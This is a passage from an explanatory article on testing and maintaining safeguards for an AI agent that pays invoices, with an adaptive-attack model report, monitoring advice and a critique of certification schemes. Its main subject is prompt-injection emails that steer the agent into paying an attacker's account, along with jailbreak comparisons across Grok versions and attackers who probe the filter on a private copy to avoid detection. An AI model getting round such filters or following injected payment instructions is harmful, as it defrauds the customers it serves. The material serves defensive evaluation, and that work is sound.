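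A fixed set is also useful for comparing versions. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal for biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields the newer model had similar or higher numbers. The maker of the invoice filter could run its own fixed set after every update and keep the more expensive adaptive test for larger changes.

### After the test

After the test, the company can follow the three steps Roque recommends: "identify, detect, react". To identify how the filter could fail, the company lists the assumptions behind its test result. For example, it may have assumed that attackers can reach the agent only by email and can't see the filter's scores.

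Roque suggests using sensors or logs to detect a failure. The company could look for a series of nearly identical emails, which suggests that somebody is probing the filter. It could also watch for an increase in emails that only just pass, or for a familiar attack that disappears from the logs while customers keep losing money. These signs won't reveal an attacker who practices on a private copy. Reading a sample of accepted emails helps only a little. If the filter accepts 10,000 emails a day and staff find no attacks in a random 300, up to about 1% of accepted emails, or 100 a day, could still be attacks. Customers would learn more by phoning suppliers to confirm payments to new accounts, because that detects the harm however the attacker got past the filter.

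To react, the company needs a plan for limiting the damage, such as suspending payments to new accounts, and someone with the authority to carry it out. Roque also asks what the next round of the conflict will look like, so the company should have independent attackers try to beat the repaired filter before relying on it again.

A new version of the filter, a new model or tool for the agent, a published attack, or a leak of the code should trigger a new test at once. So should a rise in what attackers can gain, as when people started betting on the Paris thermometer's readings. Better attack tools are also a reason to retest, as the new version of the automated attacker Shade showed.

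A test result needs an expiry date in case something changes and nobody notices. The date should depend on how fast adversaries have responded before. If criminals needed about six months to get past each earlier version of the filter, a result that expires after a year is likely to be wrong for half of that time.

Between tests, the company can run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report a way to defeat the filter. This brings in attackers the company didn't choose, who may have ideas its testers lacked. But an unclaimed prize is weak evidence that the filter is secure if few people tried for it or if criminals would pay more for the same flaw, so the company should record how many people took part and roughly how long they spent.

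### Certificates and official guidance

Common Criteria is the main international standard for certifying the security of IT products, and more than thirty countries recognise its certificates. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) explains that a certificate covers only one version of the product in one configuration, and only the security claims in a document that the vendor wrote. In the United States, those claims have to match a published list for that type of product. The laboratory may never have tested features outside the document's boundary, even if customers use them every day.

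For the penetration testing required in evaluations based on the published lists, the laboratory searches public sources for known vulnerabilities and then tests whether they affect the product. It assumes an attacker with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge, whereas many buyers would expect the testing to involve skilled attackers working for weeks. Patel notes that certified products attract exactly the attackers whom the laboratory's assumption leaves out. Researchers also found ROCA, a serious cryptographic flaw, in chips that had passed evaluations assuming much stronger attackers. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which discourages a deeper search.

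When a vendor fixes a flaw, its customers also have to choose between installing the fix, which means leaving the certified version, and keeping the certified version with the flaw. The schemes' procedures for extending a certificate to minor updates are slower than attackers. Customers also change settings over time until the product no longer matches the configuration that the laboratory tested, and nobody is responsible for noticing this. Patel writes from experience at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and doesn't estimate how often these problems occur.

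Other official guidance leaves more to the organisation's judgment. NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, SP 800-53, includes penetration testing and an optional requirement for independent testers, but lets each organisation decide how often to test. UK AISI's 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse are closer to Roque's three steps. Under them, an AI developer should state which threats its safeguards are meant to stop, collect evidence that they do, and plan how to reassess them after release. Neither document sets a maximum attack success rate, so a company that follows either still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

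### A model report

A short report on the invoice filter might contain the following entries. All of the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Filter version 4.2, with the agent and tools that customers use |
| Attacker's goal | Make the agent pay an account that the attacker chose |
| Attacker's access | Can email the agent and has the filter's code and a private copy, but can't change the user's requests |
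| Attackers | Two outside experts for 80 hours, plus an automated search, with a payment to the experts for each success |
| Cases | 120 invoice tasks that the filter's developers had not seen |
| Checks | All planted emails reached the filter, and a success required a payment to the attacker's account |
| Usefulness | The agent completed 372 of 400 harmless tasks without the filter and 348 with it |
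| Expiry | Three months after the test, or earlier if the filter, agent or tools change or somebody publishes a working attack |

The report would then show how many of the 120 cases the attackers won.

| Attack | Attempts per case | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 20 | 84 (70%) | 3 (2.5%) |
| Adaptive | 20 | 90 (75%) | 15 (13%) |
| Adaptive | 100 | 102 (85%) | 27 (23%) |
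| Adaptive | 500 | 107 (89%) | 35 (29%) |
| Adaptive | 1,000 | 108 (90%) | 36 (30%) |

The company can say that attackers with the filter's code and 1,000 attempts succeeded in 30% of cases, compared with 90% without the filter. It can also say that the agent completed 87% of harmless tasks with the filter and 93% without it. For new cases of the same kind, the 95% range for the attackers' success rate is about 23% to 39%. Going from 500 to 1,000 attempts added only one success, so more of the same search would probably add little, although a new kind of attack might add more.

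If the company advertised only the 2.5% result for the fixed list, customers might let the agent pay any invoice without supervision. The full report gives them a reason to supervise it. If the report also showed that the email announced a change in a supplier's bank details in 27 of the 36 successful attacks, a customer could require a person to confirm every new account number by phone. That would stop those attacks whatever the wording of the email.
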